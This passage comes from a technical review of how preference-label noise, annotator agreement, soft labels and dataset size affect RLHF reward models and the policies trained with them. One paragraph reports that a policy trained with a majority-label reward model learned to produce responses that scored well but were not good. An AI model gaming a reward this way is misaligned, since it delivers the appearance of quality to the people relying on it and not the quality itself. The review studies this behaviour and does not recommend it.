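Robust DPO clearly beat ordinary DPO even with 20% of labels reversed, where the earlier curve was nearly flat. This may mean that 20% noise does more harm than the curve suggests. But Qu and colleagues report no comparison with a model trained on the original labels, so robust DPO might have done better even without any reversals. The original labels also contained human errors. If 84% of them were correct, reversing 20% would leave about 30% wrong, and reversing 40% would leave about 43% wrong.

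The learned weights show that training can partly identify random errors. Qu and colleagues chose the weights so that the model's preferences would stay the same when software translated a prompt into Chinese and back. With 20% of the summary labels reversed, reversed pairs received an average weight of 0.33 and the others 0.72. With 40% of the conversation labels reversed, the averages were 0.50 and 0.52, so the weights barely distinguished them. Random reversals stand out because they contradict the pattern in the other labels, whereas errors shared by most annotators would be part of that pattern.

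### Selecting pairs by natural agreement

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) uses real annotator disagreement in OpenAI's summarisation data. Annotators split 11 to 11 on a pair of summaries that both ask whether to revisit childhood memories on a road trip across the United States or see new places. Another pair is about a woman dating a married man who is separated but still lives with his wife. One summary leaves out the separation and ends "Help me please", and all 22 annotators chose the other.

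The researchers kept only pairs that more than one annotator had judged and built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each. The first set contained the pairs with the highest agreement and the second those with the lowest, and for both the researchers favored pairs that many people had judged. The third had a spread of agreement levels similar to the original data's, and the fourth was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other random pairs.

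The model trained on the lowest-agreement set learned slowest and was clearly the least accurate. The model trained on the spread set learned fastest and reached the highest accuracy.

The researchers then compared each model's scores with expert ratings of summaries of news articles. The table gives Kendall's tau for the most accurate version of each model. Consistency means the summary matches the facts in the article, and relevance means it selects the important content. The last column is the simple average.

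| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The low-agreement set did badly on every quality. The spread set scored much higher than the high-agreement set on relevance (0.74 to 0.51) but much lower on consistency (0.35 to 0.75), so a developer who cared most about factual errors would choose the high-agreement set. On average the two were level, and the random sample beat both.

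Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Gooding and Mansoor say that the random and spread sets had similar agreement, yet the resulting models differed by 0.34 on consistency, more than the 0.23 between the spread and high-agreement sets on relevance. Each set had only 2,000 pairs, so the particular posts in it could matter as much as annotator agreement.

Finally, the researchers used each reward model to train a summarising model, T5-small. They scored its summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text. The spread set gave the highest scores before overfitting began, and the low-agreement set gave the lowest. The high-agreement set did not improve two of the three ROUGE measures.

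ROUGE is a weak test of this result. In the study's own comparison with expert ratings, the three ROUGE measures had correlations with relevance of only 0.24 to 0.41, lower than those of every reward model except the one trained on low-agreement pairs. A summarising model could follow a good reward model and write better summaries, yet score lower on ROUGE because its wording differed from the reference. The study also covers only one task. Its best-supported finding is that training mostly on low-agreement pairs works poorly. The evidence that a range of agreement levels is better than high agreement is weaker.

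### Why the two designs give different answers

Randomly reversing preference labels makes every pair less informative without changing which pairs are in the data. Selecting pairs by agreement changes the proportion of close and clear pairs, because annotators often disagree when two responses are similar in quality. A small calculation shows why both very close and very clear pairs can be poor training material.

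Suppose people care about one quality, such as detail, and two responses differ by x on it. If w is the weight people give to detail, the Bradley-Terry gap is w × x. The information that one label provides about w is

x² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the probability that people prefer the more detailed response. The table sets w at 1.

| Pair | Agreement between two annotators | Information per label |
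|---|---|---|
| Gap of 0.2 | 50% | 0.01 |
| Gap of 1 | 61% | 0.20 |
| Gap of 2.4 | 85% | 0.44 |
| Gap of 5 | 99% | 0.17 |
| Gap of 2.4, with 20% of labels reversed | 63% | 0.06 |

The most informative pairs for learning what people value have about 85% agreement. A label on a near-tie helps estimate the gap between the two responses, as the earlier theory showed, but it provides little information about what people value because the responses hardly differ. A label on a very clear pair also adds little because the outcome was almost certain. This pattern fits the poor results from Gooding and Mansoor's low-agreement set and gives one reason why the high-agreement set might not be the best.

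The last row shows why an agreement rate alone can't predict the value of labels. Annotators agree on the corrupted clear pair about as often as on the uncorrupted close pair (63% against 61%), but a label on the close pair carries three times as much information. A developer could raise agreement by preventing careless errors, which would help a lot on the clear pair, or by throwing out the close pair, which would lose useful data.

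Gao and colleagues found the same difference when they tried to repair their data by removing pairs whose true score gap was small. With stochastic or Gaussian noise, the win rate rose consistently when they removed every pair on which the Bradley-Terry model gave the better response less than an 80% chance of winning, even though this discarded over half the data. With random noise, removing pairs didn't help because the remaining pairs had the same error rate. As general precautions, they also tried penalising the model more for departing from its starting point and randomly switching off more of its connections during training. These didn't help and sometimes did harm.

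An 80% chance corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, so this filter kept many moderately close pairs. Raising the threshold to 99%, a gap of 4.6, lowered performance. The researchers attribute the decline to the smaller dataset, but they did not replace the discarded pairs, so losing informative pairs could also have contributed. The filter used the same scores that defined the correct labels. A developer would have only an estimate of those scores, so they should expect a smaller benefit.

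A reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs is an incomplete test of either design. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained models on judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. One version saw every preference equally often, and the other saw strong preferences more often. The first was about 8 percentage points more accurate than the nearest standard method, mainly because it classified more weak preferences correctly, but it did worse on strong ones. The second was less accurate but better suited to generating text. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that a model's responses can get worse when it gains accuracy on weak preferences but loses accuracy on strong ones. The preference strengths came from language models' scores, so the experiment is indirect evidence about pairs on which people disagree.

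### Training on vote shares

A developer can keep all the pairs, instead of choosing among them, and train on the split of votes for each pair. If seven annotators in ten prefer response A, a soft label records 0.7, while a majority label records only that A won.

Reward models can use soft labels directly, but the benefit is mixed. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained three-billion-parameter reward models on real votes from MultiPref and HelpSteer3. On RewardBench, a public set of response pairs, soft labels lowered accuracy from 75.9% to 71.7% with the MultiPref data and raised it from 77.7% to 79.4% with HelpSteer3. On a second benchmark, PPE-P, soft labels raised scores slightly with both datasets, from 57.1% to 59.3% with MultiPref and from 60.3% to 60.9% with HelpSteer3.

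Soft labels had a clearer advantage when the reward model was used for reinforcement learning. Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models to train a policy with one billion parameters and judged its responses with a stronger reward model. When the reward models only picked the best of several responses, soft and majority labels gave similar results. During reinforcement learning, the policy trained with the majority-label reward model soon got worse, because it learned to produce responses that scored well but weren't good. That reward model's scores were further apart, so they may have overstated small differences that the policy could exploit.

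In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the effect of a soft label depends heavily on how it enters the loss. Conservative DPO averages the losses for the two possible labels, so a soft label of 0.7 gives 70% of the loss for A winning plus 30% of the loss for B winning. It stops strengthening the preference once the model also predicts 70%. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) instead multiplies the model's preference gap by 2 × 0.7 − 1, or 0.4, before calculating the ordinary loss. At the start of training, both methods push the model 40% as hard as a certain label would. The geometric version keeps pushing towards A past that 70% prediction, and it ignores evenly split pairs.

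The researchers trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 with each method. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained models won.

| Task and opponent | One winner per pair | Conservative DPO | Geometric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday planning, against GPT-4 | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Everyday planning, against PaLM 2-L | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, against PaLM 2-L | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
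| Reddit summaries, against PaLM 2-L | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |

The geometric version gained 2 to 6 points over ordinary labels, with the largest gain on the planning data, where many soft labels were in the middle of the range. Conservative DPO usually did worse than ordinary DPO, which ignores the disagreement. It also did worse in every test by Qu and colleagues, who softened all labels equally. Yet on the planning data, conservative DPO was the best of the three at predicting which response the judge would prefer. Matching the split in preferences seems to be a different skill from writing the response most people would choose.

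In the geometric experiment, a version of PaLM 2-L, rather than human annotators, supplied the soft labels, and the same model evaluated the results. A soft label of 0.7 may reflect the model's uncertainty more than disagreement among readers, so the gains could be smaller with human votes.

### Separating quality from disagreement

A standard reward model has to represent disagreement as a small gap in scores, so it can't distinguish two equally bland responses from two that people love or hate. A variance-aware model gives each response a mean score, r, and a spread, s. It then predicts

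P(annotators prefer A) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose a blunt response has a mean of 1 and a bland one a mean of 0.5. If both have a spread of 0.2, the model predicts that 96% of people will choose the blunt one. If the blunt response has a spread of 2, the prediction falls to 60%, although its average appeal has not changed.

Preference pairs alone can't determine both the means and the spreads, because doubling them all leaves every prediction the same. Fang and colleagues proved that two extra labels for each response are enough to determine them. One label records whether the response meets a low quality standard, and the other whether it meets a high one.

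| Reward model | RewardBench accuracy, MultiPref data | RewardBench accuracy, HelpSteer3 data |
|---|---|---|
| Single score, majority labels | 75.9% | 77.7% |
| Single score, soft labels | 71.7% | 79.4% |
| Mean and spread | 73.2% | 78.7% |
| Mean and spread, with quality labels | 78.4 to 82.1% | 79.9 to 83.8% |

The spread made little difference without the quality labels, but with them, accuracy was 2 to 6 points higher than with majority labels. The quality labels came from another reward model or from the language model DeepSeek-V4, so the new model may simply have learned from a stronger one. A fair test would also train a single-score model on the quality labels. The gain also didn't appear in every test, since one version trained on MultiPref with DeepSeek's labels scored 58.2% on PPE-P, below the 59.3% of the single-score model with soft labels.

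Zhang and colleagues tested whether reward models can recognise contested pairs, which made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Training an ordinary reward model on every individual label made it less decisive in general. On MultiPref pairs where annotators agreed, its average predicted preference for the response it favoured fell from 79% to 67%. Their models that predict a distribution of scores were better at telling contested pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A developer could use these models to send contested prompts to more annotators, but the result doesn't show that a policy trained with their scores writes better responses.

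### Weighting annotators by reliability

Huang and colleagues trained models on the labels from their reliability method, leaving out ties and giving more weight to pairs on which reliable annotators agreed. When they trained Llama-3-8B with direct preference optimisation, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 35.6% to 38.3% with MultiPref and from 28.8% to 31.8% with HelpSteer2. On Arena-Hard, a harder benchmark, the gains were 2.9 points with MultiPref and 1.7 points with HelpSteer2.

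Results with other models and training methods varied more. With Qwen2.5-7B and MultiPref, the method lowered the Arena-Hard win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. The largest improvements came with SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation that had given poor results on HelpSteer2. There the method raised Llama's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 12.3% to 25.6%, still below the 31.6% the model scored before any preference training.

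Most of the benefit came from changing the labels and dropping ties. The MultiPref result was 37.5% without the weighting, while using the weighting with ordinary majority labels gave 35.8%, almost the same as standard training. The weighting may have added so little because it is mild. If all four annotators are equally reliable, an even split still counts 57% as much as a unanimous vote.

Much of the gain may have come from dropping pairs that divided annotators rather than from knowing which annotators are reliable. The method removed far more MultiPref pairs as ties than simple averaging did, so it also filtered out contested pairs. Huang and colleagues compared it with removing pairs on which annotators reported low confidence, which gave 36.1%, but they did not report a test that removed the same number of pairs by vote split alone. The gain in length-adjusted win rate was also about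 as large with HelpSteer2, where the method had no annotator identities to use.

The benchmarks may also undervalue models that respond well to prompts people disagree about. Zhang and colleagues found that language models acting as judges consistently pick a winner even when people are divided. These judges can penalise a model for asking what an ambiguous prompt means, or for refusing a request that some annotators think it should refuse. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both rely on such judges, so a training method could make a model more acceptable to a divided public and still lower its score.

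## Comparisons of dataset size with label quality

Experiments at a fixed dataset size can't show whether a developer should pay for better labels or for more of them. Studies that vary the size suggest that adding more labels of the same kind brings small gains, and that some small, carefully made datasets produce better reward models than much larger datasets do. But the small datasets differed from the large ones in many ways besides annotator agreement.

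### What another doubling adds

In OpenAI's summarisation project, each doubling of the number of comparisons, up to about 65,000, raised the reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1 percentage points. At that rate, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3.3 points, and the last 32,000 comparisons add only as much as the first 8,000 extra ones. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites OpenAI's estimate alongside Meta's Llama 2, whose reward models were still improving at 2.9 million comparisons, including public data.

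This rate also gives a rough estimate of the accuracy gained by removing random mistakes. By the effective-number formula, raising agreement from 63% to 73% multiplies the effective number of labels by about 1.8, which is roughly four-fifths of a doubling, or 0.9 points of accuracy. The estimate doesn't apply to errors that annotators share.

Shen and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size using four public datasets of about 30,000 to 200,000 pairs: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, votes from Chatbot Arena, the safety dataset SafeRLHF, and UltraFeedback, which has labels from GPT-4 instead of people. On each dataset, they trained reward models from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

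Larger training sets gave modest gains on held-out pairs from the same dataset, and the largest models gained least. SafeRLHF had the highest average gain, 2.4 to 4.7% per doubling of the training set. The models needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95% of their final accuracy, but only 10 to 25% of Anthropic's data.

On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes lowered the score. This benchmark has 2,985 tasks in four categories: ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The subject matter of the training pairs mattered more than their number. UltraFeedback gave the best results on chat at every size, while Anthropic's data did best on reasoning and SafeRLHF did best on safety.

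Shen and colleagues report that 10,000 examples from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from Anthropic's data in one category, which they don't name. It was presumably safety, since Anthropic's data did better on reasoning at every size. The smaller dataset probably did better because it covered the subject of the test. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about annotator agreement.

The researchers also tried selecting pairs whose responses differed more, while keeping the training set the same size. This often helped the smallest model but made little difference to models with a billion parameters or more.

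### Why accuracy can hide noisy labels

In a separate test, Shen and colleagues reversed a random 30% of the training labels. The table shows what share of its peak held-out accuracy each reward model kept.

| Starting model | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
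| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

The researchers describe all four datasets as extremely robust to noise, but reporting results as percentages of peak accuracy makes the damage look small, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's peak accuracy was 70%, keeping 95.4% of it means 66.8%, while keeping 78.9% means 55.2%, a loss of about three-quarters of the model's advantage over guessing.

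Accuracy also depends only on which response scores higher, not on how much higher. As the noise rate rose, the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5 but mostly stayed on the correct side of it. As explained earlier, random reversals narrow the gap between two scores without changing which is higher, as long as they affect fewer than half of the labels. If a share P of people prefer response A and chance reverses a share ε of the labels, the share of labels favouring A becomes

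P′ = ε + (1 − 2ε) × P

With ε at 0.3, large gaps shrink by a greater proportion than small ones.

| Gap without noise | People who prefer A | Labels favouring A with 30% reversed | Gap learned from those labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 55% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 73% | 59% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 95% | 68% | 0.76 |
| 5 | 99% | 70% | 0.83 |

Random errors in the scores can reverse small gaps more easily than large ones. The uneven shrinkage can also change what a policy learns. Suppose a policy could avoid one terrible response, worth 5 points, by making three other responses slightly worse, losing 1 point on each. With the original scores, it gains 2 points overall. With the noisy scores, it gains 0.83 and loses 1.12 in total, so training would push it to keep the terrible response, even though both reward models would have the same accuracy.

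Label noise can improve expected calibration error, a common measure of reward model quality that averages the gap between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. For UltraFeedback, reversing 30% of the labels lowered this error from 0.183 to 0.086, because the model had been overconfident and the noise made it less confident in all its predictions. A model that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would have no calibration error, but it couldn't tell which response people prefer.

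Predictions moved towards 0.5 fastest for Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. Shen and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's labels may have contained more errors to begin with. They also found that Anthropic's dataset has many more pairs of similar responses than the others, which is another possible explanation.

### Millions of forum votes

*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the largest scaling study here, uses votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange instead of paid annotation. It compares two answers to the same question and treats the one with more net votes as better. The study trained models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million of these pairs.

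They chose StackExchange after comparing three forums with 800,000 pairs from each. A model trained on StackExchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, against 77.0% for Reddit and 69.0% for Quora. The 15-point difference between StackExchange and Quora is far more than most doublings of a dataset would add.

With more votes, loss fell steadily for models of every size on tests of whether they could spot planted errors or well-written answers that missed the point. On questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, only the 72-billion-parameter model improved consistently. Tests of which response people or GPT-4 preferred showed no such trend, and loss on some of them rose.

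Wang and colleagues suspect that style is part of the reason. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer but 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. The second figure rose with more data, so the model relied less on length. That change would lower its score on a test whose judges favour long answers. But adjusting for length and formatting barely changed the results on HelpSteer2's labels, and the adjusted results still didn't improve with more data. Forum voters and paid annotators may value different things, in which case more votes would not teach a model what the annotators want.

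The study also trained reward models on three ordinary preference datasets, starting from the same language model each time. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model without any training on forum votes are some evidence against the claim that small datasets are better.

| Test | HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting Chatbot Arena votes | 63.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
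| RewardBench, harder chat | 81.3% | 77.5% | 81.5% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 88.0% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Harmlessness (RMB benchmark) | 72.7% | 69.7% | 62.9% |
| Arena-Hard, picking the best of 64 responses | 65.9% | 67.9% | 72.4% |

The largest dataset ranked first on 18 of the 22 measures, and the four exceptions all concerned safety. HelpSteer2 nearly matched it on harder chat with less than a hundredth as many pairs, but scored well below it on most tests of reasoning.

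RLHFlow's size needs checking because the dataset the paper links to has "80K" in its name, not "800K". If the smaller figure is right, RLHFlow has fewer pairs than UltraFeedback, so size could not explain its lead. The three datasets also have different prompts and responses.

Training the model on the 15 million forum votes before the carefully labeled HelpSteer2 raised its Arena-Hard result from 65.9% to 70.3%, closing about two-thirds of the gap to RLHFlow's. The gains from training on votes first were generally larger with HelpSteer2 than with the bigger datasets. A developer with a small budget for annotators might therefore start with free votes and spend the money on a small, carefully labeled dataset.

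### HelpSteer2 against larger datasets

HelpSteer2 is the usual example of a smaller dataset with better labels outperforming a larger one. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 separately on HelpSteer2 and three other datasets, including Anthropic's, which is more than ten times as large. The table gives each model's accuracy on RewardBench. The last column covers older preference test sets, which the researchers left out of the overall score.

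| Training data | Overall | Ordinary chat | Harder chat | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8% | 91.3% | 80.3% | 66.5% |
| Open Assistant | 79.1% | 91.3% | 59.2% | 66.7% |
| Anthropic | 73.9% | 94.4% | 54.6% | 68.8% |
| HelpSteer, NVIDIA's earlier dataset | 66.1% | 93.3% | 59.7% | 67.7% |

HelpSteer2 had a large overall lead, but it had no advantage on ordinary chat and came last on the older test sets. It was strongest at distinguishing good responses from slightly better ones, the same task its annotators performed.

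Wang and colleagues had found in early work that agreement between annotators was crucial for training, so they assigned at least three people to each response in HelpSteer2, compared with one in HelpSteer. The rise from 66.1% to 88.8% would be strong evidence for their view if this were the only difference between the two datasets, but much else changed as well.

| | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
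| Annotators per response | One | At least three |
| Prompts | Business tasks, mostly with documents | Mostly real ChatGPT conversations |
| Average prompt | 2,492 characters | 713 characters |
| Conversations with several turns | None | About 29% |
| Source of responses | One model | Three generations of NVIDIA models, another company's model and people |
| Average response | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |

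NVIDIA also grouped the HelpSteer2 prompts into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly across them, giving the most complex prompts double weight. This mixture would have exposed a reward model to a wider range of tasks and better responses even if a single annotator had judged each response. The heavy filtering described earlier changed both which pairs remained and how well their labels agreed.

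The researchers attribute part of the result to the form of the labels. The reward model learned to predict the annotators' ratings of all five qualities instead of only which response they preferred. This can't be the main explanation, because HelpSteer used the same five ratings and did worst. Wang and colleagues later compared ratings with direct preferences on the HelpSteer2 prompts and responses, and also found little difference. Their reward model scored 93.0% on RewardBench when trained on helpfulness ratings alone. With direct preferences, it scored 91.5% using the standard Bradley-Terry loss and 92.7% when strong preferences counted for more.

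The starting model also mattered. Training on all five HelpSteer2 ratings gave 88.8% with the original Llama 3 and 92.4% with a newer version that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, a gain of 3.6 points with the same labels.

HelpSteer2 was also much closer to larger datasets in annotators' time than its 10,000 pairs suggest. Its 21,362 responses had an average of 3.41 annotators each, which comes to about 73,000 sets of ratings, and NVIDIA paid for further work that it later discarded.

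### Cleaning millions of public pairs

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, compared curated and uncurated data on a much larger scale. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million after curation. In a test on an early version of the dataset, with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on a reward model trained only on a small starting set. When they curated the pairs first, scores kept rising as they added more.

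In the first step of curation, a language model described each pair, including which qualities the user probably wanted and how to judge that case. Human annotators then checked a small set of pairs. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and a language model to run any code, but they made the final choice.

The team trained a reward model and looked for checked pairs that it got wrong. For each one, they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs. A group of language models labelled these, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After eight rounds, the team had about a million pairs.

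The second stage covered the remaining millions of pairs without human involvement. A pair could stay if its existing label matched the prediction of the team's best reward model, and language models judged the pairs where the two differed. The team also trained a second reward model on only the human-checked pairs and filtered out labels that conflicted with its predictions.

These steps keep a label if it fits what the models have learned, regardless of how often people agree on it. A mistake that most annotators make could therefore survive if the models have learned it too, and a reasonable minority view could disappear. Still, many of the discarded labels seem to have been wrong. When the team reversed labels in the discarded pool and added those pairs to the training data, the average score of their 8-billion-parameter model across seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

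The most informative test concerns the human step. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs, with more help each time.

| What annotators had | Average reward model score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also the description and guideline for each pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full procedure | 74.2 |

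Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets had differed by up to 0.6 points, so the first gain of 0.4 points could be due to chance. The final gain of 3.2 points is too large to explain that way. The annotators were the same throughout, so the labels probably improved because annotators could check facts, which is closer to a gain in validity than in reliability.

In a related test, filtering by language models alone, without human examples, raised the score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. These tests cover only one round of the process, because repeating all of it would have taken too long.

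Uncurated data can be useful, despite the failure of the 12 million uncurated pairs. StackExchange votes had no human checking either, yet more of them helped models to spot errors. Liu and colleagues started from a reward model that already had good data and added pairs from many sources, so low-quality sources may have cancelled out the benefit of better ones. In a preliminary training run, a model trained on about 290,000 carefully selected pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million in their mixture, beat the best previous open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

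### Reward model accuracy and the final model

Most of these comparisons evaluate only the reward model, not the policy trained with it, which is what users see. Accuracy on RewardBench does not reliably predict even accuracy on other benchmarks. Liu and colleagues examined 31 open reward models and found that as RewardBench scores rose from about 80% to over 90%, average scores on newer tests sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same. One of their own small models scored 90.3% on RewardBench, almost five points below a much larger competing model, but had a higher average across all seven benchmarks (75.2 versus 73.8). They also cite earlier studies in which RewardBench scores had a weak or even inverse relationship with the quality of responses that a reward model selected or that came from policies it helped train.

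In NVIDIA's work on HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues used two reward models to train the same policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They then used the better reward model with a different algorithm, REINFORCE. GPT-4 judged the results.

| Reward model and its RewardBench accuracy | Algorithm | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted |
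|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | None | 55.7% | 38.1% |
| Trained on HelpSteer2, 88.8% | PPO | 49.3% | 38.2% |
| Trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer2-Preference, 94.1% | PPO | 58.6% | 43.8% |
| The same, 94.1% | REINFORCE | 85.0% | 57.6% |

With the same algorithm, the more accurate reward model produced the better policy. The less accurate one had been among the best open reward models a few months earlier, but training with it lowered the policy's Arena-Hard score. Changing the algorithm made a much larger difference than changing the reward model. The REINFORCE policy wrote longer responses, which may have helped it on Arena-Hard, but it also had a large lead on the length-adjusted test.

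How much data is enough can also depend on how the final responses are judged. In the *WorldPM* study, a 72-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 256 responses to each prompt. Results on AlpacaEval were best after 600,000 training pairs, while results on Arena-Hard kept improving until about 10 million, so a developer using only AlpacaEval would have concluded that more than 90% of the data was unnecessary. The researchers point out that Arena-Hard's judging instructions ask for concise answers and AlpacaEval's do not, and that their model favoured shorter responses as training continued.

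Accuracy and policy quality can move in opposite directions, as they did when Fang and colleagues trained reward models on vote shares from MultiPref.

Large differences in reward model accuracy are worth taking seriously, especially if they appear on several benchmarks, but a difference of one or two points on RewardBench is weak evidence that the final model will be better.

### Changing size and agreement together

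None of these studies varies agreement and dataset size separately on the same pairs. Shen and colleagues changed size and noise in separate experiments, and their noise was artificial. The HelpSteer2 and Skywork comparisons changed the content of the data along with the labels.

An experiment in HelpSteer2-Preference comes closest to comparing dataset size with label quality. Wang and colleagues had dropped the 10% of pairs on which even the three closest annotators disagreed widely, and they tested the effect of putting those pairs back.

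| Training data | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Most contested pairs removed, three closest marks used | 93.7% |
| Contested pairs included, three closest marks used | 92.7% |
| Contested pairs included, all marks used | 92.3% |

The smaller dataset with higher agreement did better, and the researchers conclude that a small, high-quality dataset is preferable to a larger, noisier one. The evidence is thin, because the differences are about a point or less and each score has a margin of error of about a point either way. Each score is also the best of up to a dozen, because the researchers tried three learning rates and reported the saved version of the model that scored highest on RewardBench.

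Even if the difference is real, it shows the effect of removing pairs that people disagree on, not of labelling the same pairs more consistently. Each RewardBench task has one answer designated as correct, so the test may favour a model trained without contested pairs. The filtered set was also no cheaper, because NVIDIA had already paid for the labels it discarded.

A fairer test would give every training set the same number of judgements. MultiPref has four annotators on each of about 10,000 pairs, so a researcher could train one reward model on a single random vote from every pair and another on all four votes from a random quarter of the pairs. Both sets would contain about 10,000 judgements and draw prompts and responses from the same source, but the first would have four times as many pairs, with less reliable labels. Repeating this at several sizes would show whether the better choice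 changes as a dataset grows.
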